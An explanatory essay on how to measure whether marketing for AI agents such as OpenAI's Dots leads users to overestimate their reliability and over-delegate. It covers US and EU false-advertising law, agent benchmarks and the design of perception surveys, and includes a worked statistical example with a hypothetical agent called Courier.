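# Measuring whether AI product messaging makes users overestimate system reliability

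## What has to be measured when AI marketing is said to mislead

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Companies now sell agents to the public for errands like booking travel, answering email and shopping. The way a company describes, demonstrates and names its agent may affect how reliable buyers think it is, and so how much work they hand over without checking it. It is fairly hard to prove that such marketing misleads, because this takes evidence about readers and the product as well as the text of the advertisement.

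OpenAI's Dots are a convenient case. The company's launch text, *Introducing dots* (September 29, 2026), called them "remarkably capable, always-on agents built to handle everything". Depending on which accounts the user connects, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that work with early subscribers had made Dots "even more reliable". But the launch text also has a section headed "You're always in control", and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a Dot may do on its own and that a separate check comes before it acts. Subscribers in the United States can approve a Dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026).

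To test the complaint that this marketing makes people think Dots are more reliable than they are, we have to measure both what customers expect and how often Dots fail. Quoting "handle everything" is not enough, since perhaps nobody takes the phrase literally. Finding a customer whose Dot bought the wrong thing is not enough either, since one bad purchase is little evidence of how often Dots fail and no evidence of what the customer expected.

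### Four links from message to delegation

The complaint involves four questions, each of which depends on the one before:

1. Message: what did the company put in front of the public?
2. Takeaway: what do people say or believe the message claimed, once they have seen it?
3. Belief against measurement: how often do they expect the product to succeed, and how often does it succeed in tests?
4. Delegation: does the belief change which tasks they hand over, or how much of the work they check?

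Evidence for one link in the chain from message to behavior does not establish the next. A saved copy of the launch page shows only what the message was. If a survey found that 40% of readers took the page to mean that a Dot can answer email without review, that would be good evidence of how they understood it. But people discount advertising, so some of the 40% may not believe what they think OpenAI claimed. The claim might also be true, in which case believing it would not be an overestimate. Even if readers do believe it and tests show that they overestimate the Dot's reliability, they may still read every draft before it is sent, because a wrong email to an employer is embarrassing and checking takes little time.

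Inferring from people's behaviour that marketing misled them is also unreliable. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) used three language models to label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and harms. The number of reports of people relying on an AI system without adequate checking rose as the technology spread between 2015 and 2025. These reports are evidence that people fail to check, but not of which advertisement, if any, they had seen.

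### Terms for the message and the takeaway

Most of the vocabulary for the first two links comes from advertising law. The net impression is the overall message that an advertisement's words, images, name and layout together convey to its audience. Express claims are those the advertiser states outright, and implied claims are those the audience infers. When OpenAI extended Dots to cheaper subscriptions in December 2026, it wrote in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that Dots "can take on ongoing responsibilities", which is an express claim. The claim that a Dot's owner can stop checking on those responsibilities is at most implied.

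The same text shows why single phrases make poor evidence. In one of its examples, a Dot notices that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". A reader who notices those last words may form a much more modest idea of the product than "remarkably capable" alone would suggest. The launch text for Presence, an agent product for businesses, is similarly mixed. In it, OpenAI (2026) used the term "battle-tested" but also told customers that the challenge was making agents "reliable enough" for high-value work. Only asking readers can establish which part of the message they retain.

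A study has to measure how the targeted audience understands a message, because the legal standard is the reasonable consumer, meaning an ordinary member of that audience. The audience for Dots has broadened. Forlini quotes OpenAI describing its first customers, on a plan costing $100 a month, as "the power user audience", but the December launch was for anyone paying $20. A newcomer may take a phrase as information when an enthusiast would read it as salesmanship, so a survey of the first customers would be weak evidence about how newcomers understand it.

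A claim is material if it is likely to affect a person's choice to buy or use the product. It can be material without anyone having shown that it led users to make poor decisions about what to delegate. Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must have before making a claim. For "even more reliable", suitable evidence would be success rates on the same tasks before and after the improvement, and OpenAI would need to have had them when it made the claim.

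### Terms for belief and reliability

Reliability is how often a system completes a specified kind of task correctly under specified conditions. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 everyday tasks, including shopping comparisons, travel plans and a search for a studio to rent. A run passed if its weighted score reached 85% and no part of the result scored below 3 on a five-point scale. The best two combinations passed 54.55% of the tasks, and the pass rate across all runs was 32.30%.

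The scores look much better on OpenAI's own test of everyday tasks, introduced in *LifeVal*. The average over 169 tasks rose from 49.3% for GPT-5.2 to 80.6% for GPT-6 Astra, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (2026), a Korean developer forum's reading of OpenAI's chart data. PyTorchKR cautions that 80.6% is an average reward, which may include partial credit, and not the share of tasks the model finished. OpenAI did not publish the full task list or the scoring method.

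Overestimation is b − r when that difference is positive, where b is the success rate a person expects and r is the rate measured in tests. Someone who expects an agent to finish 80 of 100 everyday tasks overestimates by about 25 points compared with the best result of Huang and colleagues, but not at all compared with OpenAI's average reward. Neither comparison would be adequate evidence about Dots, because Huang and colleagues tested agents through a command-line interface rather than the consumer product, and an average reward is not a completion rate. The survey question and the product test must cover the same tasks and use the same standard of success for b − r to be meaningful, and a company accused of misleading people will reasonably insist on that.

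### Terms for what people then do

Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of lawyers who relied on a language model and filed a court brief with six invented case citations. Over-delegation means handing a system a task, or leaving its work unchecked, when its real error rate makes that a bad choice. Ibrahim and colleagues, like many researchers, use "overreliance" for both. This section separates them because over-delegation is a fault in the decision, which is made before the result is known. A person who lets an agent with a poor record pay the rent has over-delegated even if the payment goes through.

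Let p be the chance of an error, L the loss if nobody catches it, and c the cost of checking. If checking catches every error, leaving work unchecked is a bad choice whenever p × L is greater than c. For example, if a wrong purchase costs $60 to put right and checking an order takes $2 worth of time, each order is worth checking when the error rate is above one in thirty, or about 3.3%.

Suppose the agent's real error rate is 10%. A buyer who believes it is 5% overestimates reliability by five points but still has good reason to check, because the expected loss of $3 per order exceeds the $2 cost of checking. A buyer who believes it is 2% expects to lose $1.20 per order, so they stop checking and lose $6 on average. Overestimation does harm here only when the believed error rate falls below the threshold at which checking is worthwhile. This is one reason why showing that a buyer holds a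 mistaken belief does not prove over-delegation, and why a small overestimate can matter more in one setting than a large one in another.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Many studies of AI products measure how much people say they trust the system. Trust is a psychological state, a willingness to depend on something because one expects good results from it. Reliance is what the person does, such as accepting a recommendation or letting a payment go through. Trust and reliance are often correlated, but Ibrahim and colleagues list other reasons for relying on a system, including saving time, reducing workload and curiosity about what it can do. For example, an office worker with a deadline may forward an agent's summary despite distrusting it.

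In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Drawing on recent experiments, they argue that trust scores do not show whether reliance is appropriate. People who place high trust in a highly accurate system can get good results even if they cannot tell when it is wrong. Low trust can lead to under-reliance, in which people reject correct advice.

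If an advertisement raises trust scores, it has changed users' attitudes. The increase does not show that users overestimate the system's reliability, because the higher trust may be deserved, or that they check its output less. An advertiser could make the reverse mistake and cite modest trust scores as proof that nobody delegates too much to the system.

### Why buyers cannot easily judge an AI assistant

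AI assistants are harder for both buyers and researchers to test than a torch advertised to give twenty hours of light, which a buyer can check by leaving it on and timing it.

An AI product has no single success rate to compare with its marketing claims. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that coding agents succeed 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. On everyday tasks, Huang and colleagues found that different models led in looking things up, in planning and in producing finished documents. Success rates can also vary with a model's effort setting: GPT-6 Sol passed 29.87% of their tasks at its lowest setting and 45.45% at its highest. A phrase like "built to handle everything" covers all these cases, so readers can't tell which success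 rate applies to their task.

The product also changes after the advertisement runs. OpenAI now labels its July 2025 launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), as outdated. The post promised an agent that could handle "complex tasks from start to finish", such as shopping for a Japanese breakfast. Forlini reports that within weeks of the launch of Dots, OpenAI began sending some tasks to models that need less computing power, and then released newer models. Such changes can make a false belief nearly true. By OpenAI's estimate, agents completed 23% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help in March 2026 and 46% in October. Someone who believed the figure was 50% throughout would have overestimated it by 27 points in March and 4 points in October. Any test of overestimation therefore needs to record a date and a model version for both the belief and the product.

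Users often cannot see the errors they would need to catch. Huang and colleagues found that research accounted for the most lost points, even among the strongest agents, often because a claim went further than the web page it was based on. A user would have to read the page to notice. Some results also become wrong later. When the researchers rescored one fixed set of outputs as prices and availability changed on the web, the average score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% in thirty days. Much of an agent's work is like what economists call a credence good, such as car repair, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using it. Better models may not help, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, errors become harder to detect as outputs become more convincing.

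Finally, people already have beliefs about AI when they see an advertisement, drawn from the news, from friends and, for many, from years of using a chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people generalised poorly from a model's successes and failures in one field to its performance in another, so someone may trust a model with a tax form because it got twenty grocery orders right. Readers who overestimate a system's reliability after seeing an advertisement may have done so before they saw it. To attribute the belief to the message, a researcher needs a comparison group, ideally one that saw the same advertisement without the disputed element.

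### Descriptions, demonstrations and names

Marketing for AI products reaches people in three main forms, and the evidence about them is uneven.

Descriptions are claims in words, such as OpenAI's and those Meta wrote for Muse, a rival agent. Meta announced Muse as "Built for Everyone" in *Introducing Muse* (2026). It also wrote that Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf", as quoted in Ortutay's *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). Descriptions are the easiest form to study by experiment because researchers can change them one phrase at a time.

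Demonstrations show the product succeeding, and they can mislead without saying anything false. Three of the example tasks that OpenAI published from LifeVal scored 93.1%, 98.0% and 90.4%, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*. All three scores are higher than the best average that OpenAI reported for any model on the whole test. The examples may be genuine, but a viewer who takes them as typical will expect too much.

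A product's name is its shortest marketing message and the one people come across most often. A name like "Dots" suggests very little about reliability, but "Autopilot", Tesla's name for a driver-assistance system, may suggest a great deal.

Perception surveys show people an advertisement and record what they take it to mean. Experiments that give different groups different descriptions of the same system can measure how those descriptions affect beliefs and sometimes behaviour. Researchers can compare those beliefs with the system's actual reliability only if they test the product itself. To measure delegation, they have to observe what people hand over to the system and what they check, preferably on tasks where the researchers already know which outputs are wrong.

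## How the law decides that an advertisement misleads

False-advertising law has the most developed rules for deciding what a message conveyed to its audience. These rules largely concern evidence, specifying who must prove what and when a judge may read the advertisement instead of asking for a survey. They cover the step from message to takeaway and part of the next step, because the claim must also be false or unsupported. They mostly do not cover delegation. Customers can over-delegate without any deceptive advertising, and an advertiser can break the law even if no customer relies too much on its product.

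### The three elements of deception

The Federal Trade Commission, the main public enforcer in the United States, explained its test in a letter to Congress known as the Deception Statement (FTC, 1983). Under this test, an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a material representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances.

Under the "likely to mislead" standard, the FTC does not have to show that an advertisement actually misled anyone. It looks at the net impression, which can differ from anything the advertiser wrote. Listerine's label put a line about killing germs directly before a line about colds and sore throats, and the Commission found that together they conveyed a promise to prevent or cure colds. Similarly, an AI product page that shows an exam score above a picture of an agent filing a tax return may suggest that the agent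 does taxes about as well as it passes exams, even if the score is real and the picture is harmless.

The reasonable consumer standard excludes fanciful readings, such as the FTC's example of a person who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But a reasonable reading need not be the usual one. A practice that misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers" is deceptive, and an advertiser is liable for a false secondary message even when the main one is accurate. Because the test is how an ordinary member of the targeted audience would understand the ad, the same sentence about Dots could be deceptive when OpenAI addressed it to newcomers but not when it addressed enthusiasts.

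The third element, materiality, often needs no separate proof. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about central matters such as safety, cost or performance. For other implied claims, it may want evidence, such as a survey or a higher price for the product with the advertised feature.

A claim can also be material because it affects how people use a product after buying it. One of the FTC's examples is a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters. By the same reasoning, a message that leads subscribers to stop reviewing their agent's emails could be material even if they would have subscribed anyway. This kind of materiality is the part of the deception test that comes closest to covering over-delegation, and the FTC would only have to show that the effect was likely.

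### When the advertisement is evidence enough

The words of an express claim establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC starts with the advertisement and considers the whole text, which phrases appear next to each other, the nature of the claim and the kind of transaction. If that does not settle the meaning, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as expert opinion, consumer testimony, a survey or a copy test (an experiment on what people take from an advertisement).

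The Commission once dismissed a case for lack of evidence about what buyers believed. Leonard Porter, a company, sold unmarked craft goods in Alaska, and the complaint alleged that buyers wrongly believed Alaska natives had made them by hand. Nobody had shown that buyers believed this, and the Commission would not infer it from the goods alone.

*Kraft v. FTC* (1992) is the leading decision on the other side. Kraft truthfully advertised that it made each slice of its Singles cheese from five ounces of milk, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The Commission concluded, without a survey, that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk. Kraft argued that the First Amendment required a survey. The federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, holding that the Commission may rely on its own reading if the implied claim is "reasonably clear from the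 face" of the advertisement (quoted in Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*). There was survey evidence on materiality, with 71% of respondents rating calcium as a very or extremely important reason for buying Singles.

In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), the appeals court in Washington also upheld the Federal Trade Commission's reading of advertisements without requiring a survey. POM's advertisements for pomegranate juice and supplements cited medical studies, sometimes with hedges such as "promising" or "initial". The Commission read many of them as claims that the products treat or prevent disease, and some as claims that science had established this.

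Neither court tested what consumers thought. Each asked whether the Commission's reading had enough support to stand, so the rulings are poor evidence of how many people read the advertisements the same way. That matters for AI products, where the disputed claim often has to be inferred from the text. A judge could easily read "files your taxes without mistakes" as a claim about accuracy. It is much less clear that "can take on ongoing responsibilities", OpenAI's phrase for Dots, implies that people can stop checking, and I would not expect a careful court to find that without asking some consumers.

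The Commission may also less often be the first to interpret an advertisement. In *Intuit, Incorporated versus Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Jones (2026) held for the Fifth Circuit appeals court that deceptive-advertising claims belong in federal court, not before the FTC's own administrative judge. The ruling does not change the test for deception.

### Evidence the advertiser must already have

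The duty of substantiation, also called the need for a reasonable basis, is separate and applies even to claims that turn out to be true. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies the company has grounds for it, so a company without grounds misleads buyers about what it knows. A company that guessed its agent's success rate and advertised the number would therefore still be in violation if the guess proved correct.

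How much evidence is enough depends on what lawyers call the Pfizer factors, after a 1972 case about a sunburn treatment. They are:

- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefits of a truthful claim
- the cost of developing evidence for it
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable

If the advertisement itself mentions a level of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have at least that much.

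Suppose a company claims that its agent pays household bills correctly. A false claim could leave customers with late fees or a missed rent payment, so the company should need strong evidence. Testing is also fairly cheap compared with a drug trial, because the company can run the agent on hundreds of mock bills and count the errors. If the claim is true, the agent would save people time, so the standard should not be so high that no company can meet it. The last factor, what evidence experts would require, is the hardest to apply. In *POM*, experts could point to the randomised controlled trial, and the court accepted a requirement of at least one such trial for disease claims but rejected a blanket requirement of two. Experts on AI agents have no test that is as widely accepted. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI scored everyday tasks in different ways and got very different results, and a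 company could probably find an expert to defend either method.

The duty to substantiate a claim makes the investigator's work easier. To show that "even more reliable" lacked substantiation, the FTC could ask OpenAI for the test results the company held on the day it made the claim. The FTC would not have to measure the reliability of Dots.

### Suits between competitors

Under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, companies can sue rivals over false advertising, but consumers cannot sue. What a company must prove depends on how the advertisement is false.

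A court can presume that a literally false claim deceives people without requiring a survey, and images can be literally false too. In *Coca-Cola v. Tropicana* (1982), a commercial showed an athlete squeezing an orange and pouring the juice into a Tropicana carton. The court found the sequence literally false because Tropicana heated its juice, and sometimes froze it, before packaging it. A video of an AI agent booking a trip in one smooth take could also be literally false if staff had completed the booking without the video showing it.

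Courts extend this rule to claims that are false "by necessary implication", where the words and context leave only one possible meaning. In *Time Warner Cable v. DIRECTV* (2007), the appeals court in New York applied it to a commercial implying that cable's high-definition picture was worse than satellite's. If the message is ambiguous, the competitor must prove, usually with a survey, that the audience understood it in the misleading sense. Some courts presume confusion if the advertiser set out to deceive.

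Competitors also have to prove that a claim is false, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser had no reasonable basis for it. However, in *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a dispute over the antacid Mylanta Night Time Strength, the appeals court in Philadelphia held that a judge may treat a completely unsubstantiated claim as false. A rival that only considers OpenAI's testing weak would still normally have to run its own tests of the agent and show that the claim is wrong.

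### How many people have to be misled

Neither the FTC nor the courts have turned "significant minority" into a number. The decisions give a rough range:

| Case | Share with the misleading takeaway | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), "Safe Tire" advertisements | 15.3% | Enough; the court suggested 10% might be too |
| *R.J. Reynolds v. Loew's Theatres* (1980), cigarette taste test | 20–33% | Enough |
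| *Novartis* (2002), antacid name and advertising | 15% | Enough |
| *Johnson & Johnson-Merck v. Rhone-Poulenc Rorer* (1994), antacid advertising | 7.5% | Too few |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Researchers now prefer the net takeaway rate, which is the share of people who took away the misleading claim from the real advertisement minus the share who did so from a control version without the challenged element. The Firestone figure is a raw percentage, so it may include people who believed that tyres were free of defects before they saw any advertisement. The FTC's expert did use a control in *Telebrands* (2005), a case about an electronic exercise belt. People who quote "the 15% rule" from these cases often miss how different a raw 15% is from a net 15%.

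Sampling error is another reason not to treat 15% as a fixed threshold. Suppose 34% of 200 people who see a real AI advertisement think the agent needs no supervision, against 19% of 200 who see the control version. The net rate is 15 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 24. The true rate could therefore be lower than the one rejected in 1994 or well inside the accepted range.

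Courts also have good legal reasons not to fix a threshold for the share of people misled. They may reasonably worry more about a small share misled on a safety matter than about a larger share misled on flavour. Under the Lanham Act, a company seeking an order to stop an advertisement generally needs to show only a tendency to deceive, while one seeking damages usually has to show actual deception. A judge who doubts a survey's questions may also give little weight to a high percentage.

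### Puffery

An advertiser can also argue that it made no factual claim. The FTC generally does not pursue "puffing", meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously, but the defence fails if they do take it seriously. When one company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle", the Commission accepted that people use "miracle" loosely, but found that the word would make the company's other exaggerated claims about the antenna more credible.

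Courts look for a measurable claim. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), "50% less mowing" was a factual claim because someone could check it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but it took on a factual meaning once Papa John's ran advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with its rivals'. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

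"PhD-level" is a borderline case. It names a real qualification, and some tests are written for people who hold one, so a company that prints the phrase beside its scores on graduate science questions is making something close to a measurable claim. Without the scores, the phrase is vaguer, since a doctorate in chemistry doesn't imply skill at booking flights. The risk is that readers will assume a "PhD-level" system can handle such everyday tasks, and a survey would have to ask about those tasks to detect that assumption.

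The phrase "your AI employee" could imply that the product can do a job with ordinary supervision and that users won't have to redo its work, particularly when it appears next to "replaces your sales team" or a comparison with a salary. It would be unreasonable to take the word "employee" literally. I think the phrase would probably pass as puffery on its own, but probably not with the salary comparison.

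Sayyed, a former FTC official, classifies several real AI slogans as puffery, including "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". That may be right, but the legal question is whether ordinary consumers take such slogans seriously, which can't be determined from the wording alone. Sayyed wants the FTC to produce surveys before it reads a claim into the slogans, and those surveys could also show that people believe them.

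### The average consumer in the EU and UK

European law relies much less on survey evidence. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, the test is whether a practice would be likely to cause the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. This is not a statistical test, and national judges decide for themselves what the typical reaction would be. In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a case about eggs sold as "six-grain" although the six grains made up only 60% of the hens' feed, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court may, but need not, commission a survey if it finds the question difficult. Britain kept the average consumer test in its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024.

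Like the FTC, European courts consider the audience a trader targets, and the directive permits exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. The main difference for a researcher is that European rulings rarely include a takeaway rate. They usually rest on a judge's estimate of how a typical reader would understand the advertisement, which cannot be compared with the percentages in the American cases.

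### The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy

In July 2026, after an executive order by President Trump, the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which addresses what AI marketing in general implies. According to Sayyed, the proposal holds that AI companies have stated or implied that their products are designed to give the "best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources. On this view, consumers therefore expect outputs free of hidden objectives, and a company that steers its system towards an undisclosed goal, such as an ideological one, may be deceiving them. The FTC (2026) named Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies to steer their systems in this way.

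The Federal Register still listed the document as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC does not appear to have issued a final version since. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

The proposal has little to do with overestimated reliability. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from "hallucinations", false outputs caused by technical limits, which it generally considers less of a concern. If an agent ordered the wrong television by mistake, that would count as a hallucination. But if its maker had advertised that it never makes such mistakes, the ordinary rules on false and unsubstantiated claims would apply.

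Most of the constitutional criticism concerns the content of answers. *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) argues that the FTC may regulate commercial speech, such as advertisements, but that most of what an AI system tells its users is not commercial. To judge whether a company had kept a promise of objectivity, officials would have to decide which answers are objective. The FTC's chairman declined to investigate Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" in 2004 for much the same reason. The comments also cite *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), where the Supreme Court held that it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private expression. Sayyed is more cautious, noting that *Moody* left open how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs, but objects that the proposal's examples of bias all concern bias in the same political direction.

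This objection is strong against policing answers about politics or history but weak against policing claims about whether an agent works, since the FTC can check whether an email went to the right address without judging anyone's viewpoint. Even Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC might have a viable claim against an AI service that made objectively disprovable health promises, like those of a publisher it pursued in 1967 for advertising that its book would help readers prevent most diseases.

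The FTC's evidence about consumers is weaker than its legal theory. The agency quotes slogans from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and cites a news report that people accept AI outputs without fact-checking more than 90% of the time. Sayyed argues that this figure may show reliance, but does not show what people expect a system's objectives to be. It doesn't show over-reliance either, which would depend on how many of the unchecked answers were wrong and how much was at stake. The slogans come from different companies with different products, and ACT, a trade association for app developers, adds that the "best output" from a children's assistant is not the best output from a creative-writing tool. Sayyed proposes that the FTC gather copy tests, surveys or consumer testimony for each company and each claim.

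## Designing a perception survey for an AI product

Diamond, Kugler and Druckman's *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (2025) helps American judges decide when to admit surveys as evidence and how much weight to give them. Most of its advice applies directly to AI products. It needs some adapting for reliability, because reliability is a rate and the usual survey question only establishes whether a person took a particular claim from a message.

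Courier is a hypothetical agent that answers email, books travel and shops for its user for $20 a month. Its web page includes the line "Hand it over and move on", and a critic complains that this makes people think nobody has to check Courier's work.

### Whom to ask

The respondents should be the people the company is trying to persuade, here adults who might pay for an AI agent in the next year. Diamond and colleagues describe a case about police software for digital evidence. The people surveyed used photographs in police work but had no influence over which software their departments bought.

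Leaving out part of the audience usually does more damage than including some outsiders, because researchers can drop any outsiders they identify but can't work out what the missing people would have answered. For example, people at running events know more about running shoes than most buyers do, so a survey of them would overestimate how well the public recognises a shoe's design. Recruiting Courier's respondents through an AI newsletter would similarly overrepresent people who know a lot about AI.

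Screening questions should not give away the survey's subject. The researcher can list ten kinds of subscription and ask which ones people have bought or expect to buy, rather than asking whether they have considered Courier. Adding a product that doesn't exist helps catch people who tick everything.

Most surveys in American false-advertising suits between companies use online panels of people who signed up to answer questions for money. Diamond and colleagues think such a panel is generally adequate for comparing two randomly assigned groups. It is less reliable for estimating exactly what share of the public holds a belief. The main risk in a comparison is that the sample lacks people who would react differently to the message. For Courier, the sample needs enough newcomers to agents and enough experienced users to report each group's results separately.

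### What to show, and to whom

Each respondent should see the whole page as it appears on a phone or computer, including any reassurance lower down, because the survey is meant to measure the net impression.

Software then randomly assigns each person to a test group, which sees the real page, or a control group, which sees the version without the disputed line. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything, including prior trust in AI, except the page they see. Telling people to answer "based on the page you just saw" is a poor substitute for a control group, because people often can't tell where an impression came from.

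Respondents should not know who is paying for the survey or what result the sponsor wants. One court excluded a survey of prison administrators because the questionnaire began by asking them to help defend New York's prison service in a lawsuit.

### Open questions, closed questions and "don't know"

A short questionnaire for Courier could run as follows:

1. "What is the main thing the company tells you about Courier on this page?"
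2. "What, if anything, does the company say or suggest about what you would do after giving Courier a task?"
3. "Which of these comes closest to what the company says or suggests?" The choices are that people need to check all of Courier's work, that they need to check some of it, that they need to check none of it, that the company says nothing about checking, and "don't know".

The open questions come first because the choices in the third question would make people think of checking. Listing options can change answers a lot. When researchers asked what children most need to learn to prepare for life, 62% chose "to think for themselves" from five options, but only 5% gave that answer unprompted. However, people answering open questions leave out what seems obvious to them. Someone who assumes that Courier needs no supervision might write only "it saves time".

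A closed question also needs balanced choices. In *Vidal Sassoon v. Bristol-Myers* (1981), respondents were asked how many shampoo brands each of 900 women had tried in a test described in a commercial. The correct answer was one, but the other four choices were all higher, and 95% of those who answered chose two or more. A question about Courier would have the same flaw if it offered four degrees of "no checking" and only one of "checking". Half the respondents should see the choices about how much to check in reverse order, because people reading a list tend to favour the first item.

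Some people won't know what the company meant, and many of them will guess if the survey has no "don't know" option. Offering the option commonly increases the share who choose it by 20 to 25%. A stricter method is to ask first whether people have an opinion, then ask the main question only of those who say yes. This tends to undercount opinions, because some respondents learn that saying "no" spares them further questions. Even a plain "don't know" option may tempt people who could have answered, so Diamond and colleagues suggest a pilot test to find out how many people really lack an opinion. Many newcomers to AI agents probably lack one, which favours including the option for Courier.

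The National Advertising Division, part of the American advertising industry's system of self-regulation, criticised a survey's yes-or-no format in February 2026. Monarch Money, a budgeting app, had surveyed its users and then advertised that "8 in 10 feel more in control of their finances". According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Monarch Money Discontinue Certain Money Management Influencer Claims* (2026), the division found that yes-or-no questions can inflate the number of people who say yes, and recommended that Monarch drop the claims. It did so even though the respondents were a random sample of users whom Monarch had not paid, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit points out. Another law firm, BakerHostetler, explains that the division was concerned about "yea-saying", the tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. Diamond and colleagues put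 the resulting inflation at about 10% across a number of studies.

Monarch made two other mistakes that would be easy to repeat with an AI product. One question asked whether the app had helped people "save more or reduce unnecessary spending", so nobody could tell which one a "yes" referred to. A question about whether Courier sounds "accurate and independent" has the same problem. Monarch also used a narrow question about knowing where money goes to support a broad claim about having a "clearer picture" of their money. Similarly, people who think the page makes Courier sound accurate may still think its work needs checking.

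Monarch used its survey to support claims about what the app did for its users, not to test what an advertisement conveys. In a perception survey, a control group removes much of the bias from yea-saying, because habitual yes-sayers turn up in both groups. But yea-saying still inflates the percentage in each group, so quoting the test group's figure alone exaggerates the problem.

Testing the questions on 25 to 75 people first can reveal ambiguities. When researchers asked how many days a week people had butter, some respondents wondered whether margarine counted. The reported figure fell sharply once the question excluded margarine. "Checking" is at least as vague as "butter", because it could mean reading every email before Courier sends it or glancing at a bank statement at the end of the month. The third question should define it, for example as looking over a piece of work before it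 takes effect.

### Coding and a fixed plan

Turning open answers into numbers leaves a lot of room for judgement. In the *Tropicana* case over the squeezed orange, Coca-Cola's expert reported that 43% of respondents thought the commercial showed fresh-squeezed juice. The trial judge counted the same answers and found no more than 15%.

As a safeguard, academic researchers usually have at least two people code every answer without knowing the purpose of the study, and report how often the coders agree. For Courier, the coders should also not know which version of the page each respondent saw. The coding rules need examples, such as counting "you can forget about it" as a no-checking takeaway but not "it saves time."

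Before collecting answers, the researcher should write down which question decides the result, how many people will take part, how "don't know" answers count and whose answers to discard. Many researchers discard people who finish in less than a third of the median time, but Diamond and colleagues note that there is no agreed standard. A researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the results can pick one that favors the conclusion they want. The report should include the data from everyone excluded and the reasons for excluding them.

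Surveys for lawsuits have a selection problem that good questions can't fix. Parties usually decide whether their expert will testify after seeing the results, and they don't have to present a survey that came out badly, so a judge may see only the one favourable survey out of three. Courts can reduce the problem by encouraging early disclosure, as the judge did in *McNeilab v. American Home Products* (1988), where the plaintiff submitted its survey plan and changed it on the judge's advice. Researchers outside court can publish a dated plan.

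### A worked example

Suppose 400 people see Courier's real page and 400 see a control page on which "Hand it your everyday tasks" replaces the disputed line. Both the product and the numbers are invented. On the closed question, 184 people who saw the real page (46%) say they don't need to check any of Courier's work, compared with 112 who saw the control page (28%).

The net takeaway rate is 46 − 28 = 18 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from sample to sample, is

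√(0.46 × 0.54 / 400 + 0.28 × 0.72 / 400) = √0.001125 ≈ 0.0335, or 3.35 points.

The 95% confidence interval is 18 ± 6.6 (1.96 × 3.35), or about 11 to 25 points. The formula assumes a random sample of the population, so the interval is approximate for a paid panel. It accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for faults in the questions or the control page.

A critic should therefore quote the 18 points, not the 46%. Courier's maker could not fairly dismiss the result as noise, since even the bottom of the interval is well above zero. Whether 11 or 18 points would be enough for a court depends on the case law, which gives only a rough and disputed range.

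The result also depends on how the researcher treats "don't know" answers. If 80 people in each group chose that answer and the researcher dropped them, the rates would become 184/320 = 57.5% and 112/320 = 35%, and the net rate would rise to 22.5 points. Keeping them in the denominator is more cautious, because a person who doesn't know what the company meant has not inferred the misleading claim.

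### How the control version changes the answer

The control page should match the real page in everything except the feature whose effect is in dispute. The same 46% can produce very different net rates with other controls, as these invented figures show:

| Line on the control page | Control group's rate | Net rate | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Set it and forget it" | 41% | 5 points | One no-checking slogan against another |
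| "Hand it your everyday tasks" | 28% | 18 points | The disputed line |
| "Check everything Courier does" | 12% | 34 points | The disputed line plus the lack of a warning |

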